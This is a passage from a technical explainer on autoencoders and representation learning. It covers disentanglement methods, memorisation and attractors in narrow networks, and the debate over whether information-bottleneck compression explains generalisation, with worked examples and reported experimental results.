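The last condition replaces independence. Suppose size and brightness each range from 0 to 1 and occur in every combination. Their sum is greatest only when both are 1, and then their difference must be 0. Not every combination of u and v can occur, so the theorem excludes the rotated code. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, where one could describe the ball's position by two coordinates along the sides or by a distance and an angle. Only the coordinates along the sides can take every combination of values on a rectangular field, while only the distance and the angle can do so on the bend of a running track.

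A test of the theorem used 720 networks trained on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. The networks were normalising flows, which are reversible and so cannot discard any information. Without a penalty for directions that are not perpendicular, they fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Adding the penalty often made recovery close to perfect, and the results were about as good whether or not the factors depended on each other.

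The artificial data was designed to meet the conditions, but ordinary pictures may not meet them. Even the discs fail the first condition. Enlarging a disc with a slightly blurred edge and making it brighter both lighten the pixels around its rim, so the two changes are not perpendicular. Simon and colleagues argue that perpendicular effects are part of what makes something a separate factor. By that definition, a disc's size and brightness would not be separate factors, which is hard to accept.

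### Units with only a few values

Hsu and colleagues take a more practical approach called latent quantisation. They restrict each code unit to ten values, which the network learns, and train with unusually strong weight decay. Suppose the size and brightness of the discs are whole numbers from 0 to 9. Two units with ten values each can store them separately, but they can't store the rotated code, because the sum and difference of two such numbers can each take 19 values. The network could still assign the 100 possible discs to the 100 available codes in a scrambled order, but weight decay should discourage this because scrambling requires a more complicated encoder and decoder.

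They tested the method on four sets of pictures, including photographs of a real robot arm, with twice as many code units as factors. Average modularity was 0.40 for a plain autoencoder, 0.59 for a β-VAE and 0.76 for the quantised autoencoder. Without the strong weight decay, the quantised autoencoder scored only 0.63, so the limit on values was not enough by itself.

Hsu and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the method works so well. They also worry that it suits the test data too well, because the factors in those pictures have separate values, much like the units. Before the final runs, they picked the best-performing settings for each method, which someone who did not know the true factors could not do in the same way.

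*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) later combined fixed values for each unit with two further restrictions, a penalty on dependence between units and a penalty on how units interact in the decoder. Average modularity was 0.78 on the same four sets of pictures, and leaving out any of the three restrictions made the results worse.

Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, replaced single units with long vectors. Their code has several slots, each with a fixed random vector as its label. The network combines each label with a value vector in a way that it can approximately reverse, and adds the results together. To read a slot, it reverses the combination with that slot's label and picks the nearest vector from a learned list. On the same kinds of pictures, average modularity was 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the quantised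 autoencoder. (Both used different layers and fewer units or slots than in the original study, so the 0.65 is not comparable with the earlier 0.76.)

The improvement is small, and the quantised autoencoder still did better on the robot arm. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues proved that the slots interfere little with one another when the vectors are long, but they did not prove that each slot will match a true factor. The slots share one long vector, so the layer can be widened to reduce interference without changing the number of slots.

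### Reading a code without its axes

People can still learn from a code as a whole when its units have no separate meanings. Rotating the code preserves its number of dimensions and the distances between examples, so they can count the factors, as in SciNet's qubit experiments, or look for clusters of similar cases. They can also check what the code leaves out. If no function of the code predicts a disc's brightness, the network has discarded the brightness, regardless of how the code's axes are oriented. Distances are less reliable in nonlinear codes, because a one-to-one function can stretch some regions and squeeze others.

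With some labelled examples, a person can also find a factor that no single unit represents. Hsu and colleagues tested a plain autoencoder on pictures of coloured objects in a room. Its units mixed the factors (modularity 0.41), but a simple linear model could still predict the factors from them almost perfectly (explicitness 0.98). One could then move the code along the direction for a factor and check whether the decoded picture changes as expected.

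Separating the factors does not necessarily make them easier to learn from, either. Locatello and colleagues compared how well classifiers predicted the true factors after training on 100 labelled examples and on 10,000. Networks with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably need fewer examples.

But fitting a direction requires someone to name the factor first. A physicist who does not yet suspect that damping matters has no labels for it, and will not discover it by looking at mixed units one at a time. The axes therefore matter for discovering new factors, though they may not matter for checking a factor that people already know. On the photographs of the robot arm, the plain autoencoder had much lower modularity than the quantised one (0.37 against 0.61), but the linear model predicted the factors better from the plain autoencoder's code, with an explicitness of 0.72 against 0.63.

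## Whether a narrow layer stops a large network from memorising

A network that memorises fits its training examples one by one without learning anything that applies to new ones, so its code may contain no factors for people to find. A narrow layer is supposed to prevent this by leaving too little room to store each example. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give a counterexample in the *Autoencoders* chapter of their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, using the narrowest possible code, a single number. The encoder gives each training example its own number, and a powerful decoder turns that number back into the example.

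### Numbering 1,000 images

Suppose there are 1,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels and the code has one unit. The encoder gives the first image a code of 1, the next a code of 2, and so on up to 1,000. For each pixel, the decoder needs a function of the code c that takes the right brightness at 1,000 points. A layer of 999 ReLU units is enough:

brightness = a + w₁ReLU(c − 1) + w₂ReLU(c − 2) + … + w₉₉₉ReLU(c − 999)

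Each term changes the slope at one whole number, so the function can connect each image's brightness to the next with a straight line. The decoder uses 999 weights and a constant for each pixel, or 784,000 numbers for all 784 pixels. The 1,000 images contain the same number of pixel values, so the decoder has in effect copied the training set into its weights.

The training error is zero, but the code is unrelated to what the pictures show. If image 412 is a shoe and image 413 is a coat, the network outputs a blend of the two for any new picture with a code of 412.5.

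Numerical precision does little to prevent memorising. The usual 32-bit format for activations can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million, so one unit could give each of far more than 1,000 images its own number. Noise in the code is a stricter limit. If 1,000 codes are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, neighbours are 0.001 apart, and noise with a spread of 0.01 makes an image hard to tell from the ten nearest on either side.

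The decoder would also have to be very steep. If neighbouring images are 10 apart and their codes differ by 0.001, the output has to change 10,000 times as fast as the code. Training usually starts from small random weights, which give much smoother functions, and weight decay penalises the large weights that steep slopes need. Large training steps also discourage such steep solutions, as in Jacot's theory.

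Goodfellow and colleagues write that this exact scenario does not occur in practice. Jacot's networks never fitted their data with too few dimensions either. The example still shows that a narrow layer does not guarantee that a network won't memorise its data. The layer limits the number of directions in which the code can vary, but the number of examples a network can store also depends on its decoder.

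### Training examples as attractors

Real networks might store examples in a less orderly way. One test for this is to feed an autoencoder's output back in repeatedly, which is possible because the output has the same form as the input. An input that the network returns unchanged is a fixed point. A fixed point is an attractor if repeatedly applying the network to any input close enough to it gives outputs that converge to it.

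Suppose a network with one input has learned the function f(x) = 3 + 0.5(x − 3). It returns 3 unchanged, so 3 is a fixed point. If each output is fed back in as the next input, 5 becomes 4, then 3.5, then 3.25, so 3 is also an attractor. If the slope were 1.5, 5 would become 6, then 7.5, and move away from 3. With many inputs, a fixed point is an attractor if all the eigenvalues of the network's Jacobian (its matrix of slopes) at that point are below 1 in absolute value.

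The linear autoencoder for the water tank has no attractors of this kind. It changes the faulty readings (4, 8, 8.9) to (4.2, 8.4, 8.4), and further passes leave them there because it returns every point on its line unchanged. A network that had stored training examples with depths of 2, 4 and 6 metres might instead pull the readings to (4, 8, 8). Attractors at the training examples are a sign that the network treats those examples differently from equally plausible cases between them.

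*Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2020) reports such attractors in ordinary autoencoders trained until the error almost vanished. In one network with ten layers of 1,024 units, all 500 training photographs became attractors, so repeatedly applying the network to a damaged photograph often restored the original. The researchers found no attractors besides the training examples when they started from 40,000 other photographs and 20,000 images of random noise. The network restored damaged photographs about as often as a program that picks the nearest training image.

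They also trained networks to turn each item in a sequence into the next, and the last into the first. Starting from noise, these networks settled into repeating the whole sequence. One reproduced 389 frames of the cartoon *Steamboat Willie*, and another reproduced eight seconds of speech.

### How narrow these networks were

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same width for every hidden layer of a network. Some of these layers were much narrower than the input:

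| Training examples | Size of each example | Units per layer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 photographs | 4,096 pixels | 1,024 | 10 |
| 2,000 handwritten digits | 784 pixels | 2,048 | 10 |
| 1,000 small grey photographs | 1,024 pixels | 2,048 | 10 |
| 389 film frames | 16,384 pixels | 1,024 | 16 |
| 8 seconds of speech | 22,050 numbers | 15 | 36 |

The networks for photographs, film frames and speech therefore memorised despite their bottleneck layers. In the speech network, each layer had 15 units for an input of 22,050 numbers.

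But all five networks had more units per layer than training examples. Eight examples span at most eight dimensions, so a layer of 15 units can keep everything that distinguishes them. A layer that is narrower than the input but has more units than there are training examples does not force the network to find anything the examples have in common.

A further experiment used 100 handwritten digits and varied the network's width and depth. All the layers were narrower than the 784-pixel input. The table shows how many digits became attractors.

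| Depth | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 16 | 22 | 38 | 49 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

Narrower layers generally stored fewer digits, but depth mattered more. At a depth of 31, cutting the width from 512 to 128 made little difference.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues calculated the strength of the attraction for a network with one hidden layer and one training example, assuming special starting weights and an exponential activation function. With one hidden unit, the largest eigenvalue at the training example is 0.6, so each repetition removes at least 40% of a small deviation. The eigenvalue falls to 0.28 with two units and 0.16 with three. The narrowest possible layer therefore weakens the attraction without removing it. They also proved that, for many activation functions, other weights would fit the example just as well without making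 it an attractor, so the attraction results from training and does not follow from an exact fit alone.

### Memorised and still accurate

A network can store its training examples as attractors and still reconstruct new ones. The network trained on 2,000 digits stored all of them as attractors, yet after a single pass it reproduced 58,000 other digits with an average error of only 0.0135. A new digit turned into one of the training digits only after repeated passes. If the slope around an example is 0.99, one pass moves a nearby input 1% of the way to the example, but hundreds of passes move it most of the way.

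Other networks replace a new input with a training example in a single pass. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, trained a network with 14 layers of 128 units on 20 images of digits, and it turned arbitrary images into one of those 20. This failure doesn't show up in the training error, which makes the network look perfect.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, can memorise in this way only if they have enough layers. To output a stored picture whatever the input, a linear network must let every input pixel affect every output pixel. If each filter reaches one pixel in every direction, a pixel at one edge of a 28-pixel-wide image can affect the opposite edge only after 27 layers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that a linear convolutional network with fewer layers than this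 cannot memorise arbitrary images, however many filters each layer has.

### Learning to copy from one picture

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) tested memorisation in an extreme case by training networks to reproduce a single picture of a 7. A network could do this by copying whatever it receives, which they counted as generalisation, or by always drawing the same 7, which they counted as memorisation.

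Trained on one picture of a 7, convolutional networks with up to five layers learned to copy their input fairly accurately. Networks with 20 layers output the 7 whatever the input, and those of intermediate depth behaved like edge detectors. One picture can be enough to learn copying because each filter is applied to a different patch at each of the 784 positions. Consistent with this, training on smaller pictures, which contain fewer patches, made networks more likely to produce the same output for every input.

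Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, did not learn to copy. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single linear layer reproduces the part of a new image that is proportional to the training picture and turns the rest into random noise. Deeper networks tended to produce the same output for every image.

These experiments did not test narrow layers. The fully connected networks had 2,048 units per hidden layer for 784 pixels, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose architectures that could represent exact copying. When they varied the number of channels (the separate filters in each layer) in five-layer convolutional networks, the narrow networks did worse. Networks with three channels reproduced the training picture but often lost the centre of other pictures, while those with 1,024 channels showed no apparent overfitting. In networks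 with 20 layers, extra channels barely helped.

Copying is also the wrong goal for an undercomplete autoencoder, which cannot copy every possible image. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that the identity function reconstructs any test set perfectly without training. A network shows better evidence of useful learning if it reconstructs new images well when they resemble its training images and badly when they are unrelated. A wide network can show this pattern too. Zhang and colleagues trained a fully connected network with ten layers on 60,000 digits, and it reproduced new digits well but other kinds of picture poorly.

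### The narrowest codes

A layer with far fewer units than there are training examples is a harder test. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) trained 30 convolutional autoencoders, with codes of 2 to 512 units, on small photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Starting from the codes of training images, they repeatedly decoded and re-encoded until the codes stopped changing. They then decoded these final codes, called attractors, and measured how closely each resulting image resembled its nearest training image.

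The networks with 2 to 16 code units had the attractors most similar to training images, and they also had higher test errors. Judged by that similarity, narrowing the code increased memorisation in this experiment.

Fumero and colleagues attribute this to over-regularisation, meaning restrictions so strong that the network cannot fit even its training data well. A decoder with two code units can only produce pictures on a two-dimensional surface, but the photographs vary in many more ways. The network maps every input onto that surface, and repeated passes bring it to one of a limited number of pictures.

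Overfitting has a different cause. The network has more than enough capacity for its data, so it can fit each image separately. In a separate experiment, Fumero and colleagues fixed the code at 128 units and varied the amount of training data. The fewer training images the network had, the more closely its attractors resembled them.

A researcher who finds attractors that look like training images therefore also needs to check the training error. If it is high, the code is probably too narrow, and widening it should help. If it is close to zero while the test error is high, the network has overfitted and needs more data or a suitable restriction. Narrowing the code makes sense only in this second case.

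Resemblance to a training image is also weaker evidence of storage than exact recovery. Fumero and colleagues tracked a digit network with 128 code units through training. At first, almost every input led to a single attractor, and resemblance to training images was high during the first passes through the data, before the network could have stored many individual digits. A blurry, typical digit would also resemble some training image, so the narrowest networks may have been producing typical pictures instead of storing particular ones, though that would still be a poor way to represent new inputs.

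In networks that generalised well, the decoded attractors looked less like whole pictures. For example, the attractors of the autoencoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion looked like textures and geometric patterns. Fumero and colleagues calculated 4,096 attractors from pure noise, then tried to reconstruct images from six datasets by adding up a few attractors for each image. This gave lower errors than using the same number of random directions. An attractor can therefore be either a memorised picture or a part that can be reused in many pictures.

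### The shape of a convolutional code

The code of a convolutional autoencoder is usually a stack of small maps instead of a list. Each position in a map corresponds to a region of the image, and the channels are the numbers stored at that position. For photographs of 96 by 96 pixels with three colours, a code of 432 units can have these shapes:

| Height and width | Channels | Image area per position |
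|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 48 | 32 × 32 pixels |
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 16 × 16 pixels |
| 12 × 12 | 3 | 8 × 8 pixels |

All three codes are 64 times smaller than the image. If only the number of units mattered, they would work equally well. Manakov, Rohm and Tresp (2020), in *Walking the Tightrope*, tested this by training 108 autoencoders on cartoon characters, celebrity faces and varied photographs. The codes ranged from 1/64 of the image's size to its full size.

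Networks whose codes had greater height and width had much lower test errors, while extra channels helped only slightly and not in every case. Late in training, test error rose mostly in networks whose codes had small height and width or very few channels, and it tended to level off in those with taller and wider codes. Training errors were fairly similar, so the shape of the code mainly affected how well the networks handled new images.

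Manakov and colleagues do not explain why shape matters so much. One possible reason is that the decoder uses the same filters at every position. These filters can learn from 144 positions in each image with a 12 × 12 code, but only nine with a 3 × 3 code, where each position must also represent a much larger area.

A network with enough room to copy its input does not always learn to do so. The full-size codes had as many units as the image had values, yet the networks did not simply copy their input, even after 1,000 passes through only 634 cartoon characters. Copying would have brought the test error to zero, but the error stayed well above that. On the faces and varied photographs, linear classifiers also did better with the codes than with the raw pixels, so the encoders had reorganised the information. On the cartoon characters, the classifiers did about equally well with either.

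Although the networks did not copy their inputs, they still overfitted on the cartoon characters, where the test error was much higher than the training error. But classifiers that used the codes did almost equally well on images from the autoencoders' training sets and on new ones. Manakov and colleagues suggest that the overfitting may occur mostly in the decoder, while the encoder stays fairly general. If they are right, an autoencoder that reconstructs new images badly can still have a useful code.

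### Noise and the width of the code

Noisy training data give a network something useless to memorise. Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* that when a linear autoencoder is trained on noisy examples and tested on clean ones, widening its narrowest layer never increases the test error. The width of the other layers makes no difference. Widening the narrowest layer adds directions to PCA's subspace without removing any, so the network keeps at least as much of a clean input as before.

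The proof assumes that there are enough training examples to vary in every direction of the input, so it does not cover cases such as the 500 photographs, where there are fewer examples than pixels. It also assumes that the test inputs contain no noise. If the readings from the tank's instruments are (4, 8, 8.9) and the true values are (4, 8, 8), a code with three units can return the readings unchanged, with a squared error of 0.81. The one-unit code does better because it removes part of the noise, returning (4.2, 8.4, 8.4) with a squared error of 0.36.

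Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025) analysed this task in *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections on the Generalization of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*. Their networks learn to remove noise from their inputs, with too few training examples to determine the weights uniquely. A wider bottleneck reduces bias, the error from discarding real structure, but increases variance, the error from fitting chance patterns in the training sample. The best width therefore balances the two, as older arguments for narrow layers predicted.

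Nonlinear autoencoders are less predictable. Rahimi and colleagues simulated data with 50 measurements driven by fewer factors, and added noise to a share of the training examples. They varied the widths of the code and the hidden layers on either side of it. When 90% of the examples were noisy and the noise was about 30 times as strong as the signal, the test error showed double descent, with its peak where the network became just large enough to memorise the noise.

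The networks memorised noise even though all of these codes had fewer units than the input. Changing the width of the code did change the network size at which the error peaked. Past that peak, widening the layers around the code reduced the test error, so a more powerful decoder was not always worse.

When Rahimi and colleagues added heavy noise to measurements of gene activity in single cells, they found triple descent, in which test error peaks twice as networks get larger. With less noise, test error in some cases rose again for the largest networks instead. For some network sizes, training on 10,000 simulated examples gave a higher test error than training on 5,000, because the extra data moved the peak to larger networks.

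The solvable model of Conde Mendes and colleagues showed that the network with the lowest test error may not have the best features. The best size for a practical task can also differ from the size with the lowest test error. Rahimi and colleagues used autoencoders to pick out unusual photographs of celebrities, which should be harder to reconstruct. The smallest networks did best and medium-sized ones did worst, although the test error had no double descent.

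### Codes made of examples instead of features

A narrow layer can also hold memorised examples in superposition. In a training set of 1,000 images, one could treat "this is image 412" as a feature that is present in only one image. Such features are well suited to sharing dimensions because they are rare and never occur together.

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) showed this with Elhage and colleagues' toy model. They trained it on fixed datasets of different sizes instead of an endless supply of new examples. The inputs had 10,000 sparse features, and in the main experiment the hidden layer had only two units.

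With few training examples, the examples' codes formed a regular polygon, while the feature directions had no clear order. With a very large dataset, the directions of some features formed a polygon instead. Test error peaked between these two regimes, which is another case of double descent.

The width was the same in both regimes, so the amount of data determined whether the code represented examples or features. Two units were also enough to memorise more than two examples, which shows that a layer can store training examples individually even when it has fewer units than examples. However, this toy model is far simpler than a network for photographs.

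### Conditions that matter besides width

Whether a network with a narrow layer memorises depends on several other conditions:

- **Data:** More examples make it harder to store each one separately. When Manakov and colleagues varied the number of celebrity faces, networks trained on 2,000 began to overfit early. With more than about 50,000, the test error came close to the training error and hardly improved further.
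- **Noise:** Noise in the training data gives the network accidents to memorise. In the simulations by Rahimi and colleagues, the peak in test error disappeared when no more than 20% of the examples were noisy, or when the noise was only as strong as the signal. Noise in the code has the opposite effect, because it makes neighbouring examples harder to tell apart.
- **Decoder capacity:** A deep or wide decoder can store examples that the code merely points to. But the second descent means that shrinking the decoder can also raise the test error.
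- **Shape of the code:** In convolutional networks, a code with larger maps can generalise better than a code with the same number of units and smaller maps.
- **Regularisation and training method:** Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with eleven layers of 256 units on 100 small grey photographs. Depending on the activation function and training method, between 2 and 100 of the photographs became attractors. Weight decay did not prevent this. In the two cases where they could compare results with and without it, weight decay raised the number from 10 to 18 and from 2 to 22.

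## Whether compression is what makes networks generalise

Since a narrow layer does not always prevent memorisation, one influential theory is about the amount of information in a layer's code rather than its number of units. According to this theory, networks do well on new data because their layers discard most details of the input and keep what the answer depends on. Testing this requires measuring how much information about the input a layer keeps.

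### Counting information in bits

Suppose a tank's depth is 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres, each equally likely, and an alarm should sound from 3 metres up. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the depth, so the uncertainty about it, called its entropy, is 2 bits. A code that records only whether the depth is at least 3 metres leaves two possible depths, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The code has removed 1 bit, and this reduction is the mutual information between the depth and the code. For an input X and a layer's activations T, the general formula is:

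I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T)

H(X) is the entropy of the input, and H(X | T) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows T.

| What the code records | Bits about the depth | Bits about the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The exact depth | 2 | 1 |
| Whether the depth is at least 3 metres | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the depth is odd or even | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The information bottleneck objective, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, weighs the two columns against each other. The best code is the one that minimises

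I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where Y is the target, in this case the alarm. With β = 3, the four codes score −1, −2, 1 and 0, so the best one records only what the alarm needs. With β = 0.5, they score 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, and the best one records nothing. A larger β therefore keeps more information, the opposite of its effect in the β-VAE.

The number of units does not appear in this objective. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why it matters so little. An activation function that always rises, such as tanh, gives different inputs different activations for almost any choice of weights, even when a layer has fewer units than the one before. If there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, a layer of two tanh units keeps all 12 bits throughout training. If the inputs are continuous, the mutual information is infinite. (A ReLU can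 lose information, because it turns every negative number into zero.)

### Fitting first, compressing later

The claim that networks compress as they learn comes from *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017). The paper's networks had twelve binary inputs, one for each of twelve points on a sphere. The binary label followed a rule that rotating the sphere did not affect. A typical network had seven hidden layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 tanh units.

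There were only 4,096 possible inputs, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby could run all of them through the network. They divided each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins, treated activations in the same bin as identical, and counted how often each pattern of activations occurred in a layer. From these counts they calculated each layer's information about the input and about the label. They repeated this for 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples.

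When Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks on 85% of the inputs, the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. They linked this change to the training steps, which at first pushed the weights in a consistent direction and later were mostly random. They argued that these random steps erase details the network does not need, and believed that the resulting compression is largely why deep networks do not overfit.

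Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own results with little data complicate the argument that compression makes networks generalise. When they trained on 5% of the inputs, the layers still compressed but also lost information about the label. The researchers attributed this overfitting largely to the compression.

The theory also gives no reason to expect interpretable units. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible change to the code, so a code that separates a disc's size and brightness has the same mutual information as one that reversibly mixes them. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that interpreting single units could be meaningless, because a huge number of different networks perform almost equally well.

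### What the bins were measuring

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the hidden layers' information about the input rose and never fell. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, and when they estimated the information in other ways.

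They traced the difference to the bins with a network that has a single hidden unit. The unit multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight w and applies tanh. At a moderate w, the activations spread over many of the 30 bins, which can hold at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. At a very large w, nearly every activation is close enough to −1 or 1 to land in one of the two end bins, so the measured information drops to about 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. No information is actually lost, because tanh is still reversible. A ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading as the weight grows.

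Measuring information with fixed-size bins can also give different results for networks that behave identically. Multiplying a linear hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output, and therefore the test error, unchanged. But the activations spread over about ten times as many bins, which adds about log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks like this.

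They also tested the proposed cause of compression, the randomness that comes from sampling examples. When they removed it by training on the full dataset at every step, the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. Some networks generalised without compressing, and others compressed but did not generalise.

One of their experiments partly supports the theory. When only some inputs were relevant to the task, the hidden layer lost information about the irrelevant ones. But this happened while the network was fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards, and the layer's total information about the input could still go up.

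Goldfeld and colleagues made the information finite by adding a little random noise to every hidden unit, during both training and measurement. With small amounts of noise, the networks made about 50 errors on a set of handwritten digits, about the same as without it. Some of the noisy networks compressed, and in all of them the information varied with how tightly the activations clustered.

Clustering can reduce the information a noisy unit carries about its input. For example, a unit might have four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 belongs to the second class. As long as the four activations are far enough apart to distinguish through the noise, the unit carries 2 bits. If training pushes the first three together until the noise hides their differences, the unit carries only 0.81 bits, because two groups remain and one is three times as common as the other. Goldfeld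 and colleagues showed that binned estimates in networks without noise also measure clustering. They concluded that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

### The defence, and cleaner measurements

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby anticipated part of this criticism. They argued that information is useful for studying learning only when there is some noise, because without it a simple rule and a random labelling can have the same mutual information. On this view, the noise is a deliberate part of the measure. But researchers still have to choose how much noise to assume, and networks that compute the same function can respond differently to it.

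Other defenders changed what they measure. According to *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Patel and Shwartz-Ziv showed in 2024 that gradient descent reduces the local rank of hidden activations, roughly the number of directions in which they vary near a given example. The 2026 paper treats this, along with the falling dimension of later layers, as evidence that networks remove variation irrelevant to the task. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) rebuilds the theory around synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination. For example, if either of two switches can turn a lamp on or off, one must know both positions to tell whether it is lit. The paper reports that functions with more synergy generalise better, which differs from the original claim about discarding information.

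Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the measurement problem by using hidden units that are either on or off, so the information is finite and can be estimated without bins. But counting activation patterns across 10,000 test images is reliable only for layers of up to about ten units. In wider layers, nearly every image can have its own pattern, and the estimate stays near log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits.

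They trained 375 networks. In a large majority of experiments, compression left the layer with at least 25% less information than at its peak. The rank correlations below, between the information a layer kept and the network's accuracy on test images, varied. A negative number means that compressed layers went with better accuracy.

| Images | Network | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units | −0.76 |
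| Handwritten digits | Narrow layer just before the last hidden layer | 0.68 |
| Handwritten digits | Narrow layer in the middle | 0.78 |
| Clothing | Narrow layer just before the last hidden layer | 0.86 |
| Small photographs | Standard convolutional network | −0.64 |
| Small photographs | Same design with other layer widths | 0.49 |

Among the networks with a narrow layer, those that compressed more were less accurate. Part of this must come from the design, because the narrow layers had between two and ten units. Two on-off units can form only four patterns, too few to distinguish ten digits. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a layer can lose information either by dropping irrelevant details or by becoming useless for the task, like the code that records whether the depth is odd or even.

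Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* that a layer can have low information without clustering, because strong noise lowers the information even if the examples of each class are widely scattered. They compared clustering and information in about 500 networks of eight designs, all with noise that keeps the information finite. The relation was nonlinear and changed direction under some training settings. They suspect that how well a network generalises affects both quantities, but they left that to future work.

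### Kawaguchi's bound

None of these experiments rules out a mathematical guarantee that a network with compressed activations will generalise. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured one in 2019, but their argument treated the encoder as independent of the training data. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a counterexample to the conjecture in 2020.

Suppose the labels in such a counterexample are coin flips. The encoder looks up each training image in a stored list and outputs its label, and it outputs 0 for any other image. Because the encoder has memorised the training set, its code can be a single on-off value, which holds at most 1 bit about the input. The training error is zero, but the network is right on only half of new images.

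Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, added a term for what the encoder has learned from its training data. Let S be the training set, n the number of examples in it, and E the encoder, here meaning all the layers up to the one that produces T. With high probability, the gap between test loss and training loss is at most of the order of:

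√[(I(X; T | Y) + I(E; S) + 1) / n]

The first term is the information that the activations keep about the input beyond what can be learned from the label. In the tank example, it is 1 bit for the code that records the exact depth and 0 bits for the code that records only what the alarm needs. The second term measures how much the encoder depends on the particular training set. It is zero if the encoder was fixed beforehand, for example by training on other data. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a separate version of the bound for that case.

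The proof is based on counting. If the activations carry few bits beyond the label, they take only a limited number of typical values, and a moderate number of examples is enough to check how the rest of the network handles each value. Training could have produced many different encoders, so the proof has to cover all the likely ones, and their number grows with I(E; S).

With 10,000 training examples and 4 bits of surplus information, the formula gives about 0.02 for a fixed encoder. The encoder that stores 10,000 coin flips adds at least 10,000 bits, which raises the result to at least 1 and makes the guarantee useless. (Both figures ignore the constants in the full bound.)

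Kawaguchi and colleagues assume a finite number of possible inputs and encoders, as on any digital computer, and extend the result to some continuous cases. They also answer the complaint about arbitrary bins. Coarser bins lower the measured information, but they can also change the network's output by merging different activations, and the extended bound adds a term for that change.

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, doubt that the bound works as claimed. They note that its "constants" contain further entropies, so it depends on the total entropy of the activations and the encoder. This makes no difference if the encoder and its training are deterministic, because the two versions are then equal. Their more serious objections are that one factor might grow exponentially with the entropy of the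 activations, and that it is unclear why I(E; S) should stay small as the training set grows. They prove a different bound, based on how briefly one can describe the activations for the training and test examples together.

*Towards the Generalization of Multi-view Learning* (2025) extends Kawaguchi's result to data with several views of each example, such as pictures of one object from different angles. It reports a tighter bound for that case, and with a single view the bound shrinks at a comparable rate, roughly 1/√n.

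### From the encoder to its weights

The encoder term is hard to measure because it depends on all the training sets that one might have drawn. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved that the term is never larger than the average number of bits needed to write down the encoder's weights. Using this number instead makes the bound looser, but it connects the information bottleneck to the older idea of minimum description length, in which the best model is the one that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help.

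Writing down millions of weights efficiently is also difficult, so Yang and colleagues use an indirect measure called prequential regret. They divide the training set into blocks and train the network on more and more of them. Before adding each block, they use the network's predictions to encode that block's labels. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted confidently and correctly takes almost none, and a label given a probability of one half takes 1 bit. The regret is the total number of bits minus the number needed to encode the same labels with the final network.

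Suppose there are 10,000 labels, each taking one of two equally common values. If a network finds the rule after 100 labels and then predicts the rest almost with certainty, its regret is about 100 bits. If the labels are random and the final network memorises them all, the regret is about 10,000 bits.

Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on small photographs, and Yang and colleagues reused the same range of settings. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the gap in loss between training and test images.

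| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Information about the input, in the layer that keeps least | 0.72 |
| Information that all the weights hold about the training set | 0.25 |
| Kawaguchi and colleagues' combination of activations and encoder | 0.84 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 |

The combined measure's lead depends on the type of correlation. When Kawaguchi and colleagues compared only the ranking of the networks, the average information in the activations did about as well as the combined measure (0.85 against 0.84). The information in the weights alone did badly, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating it for so many weights.

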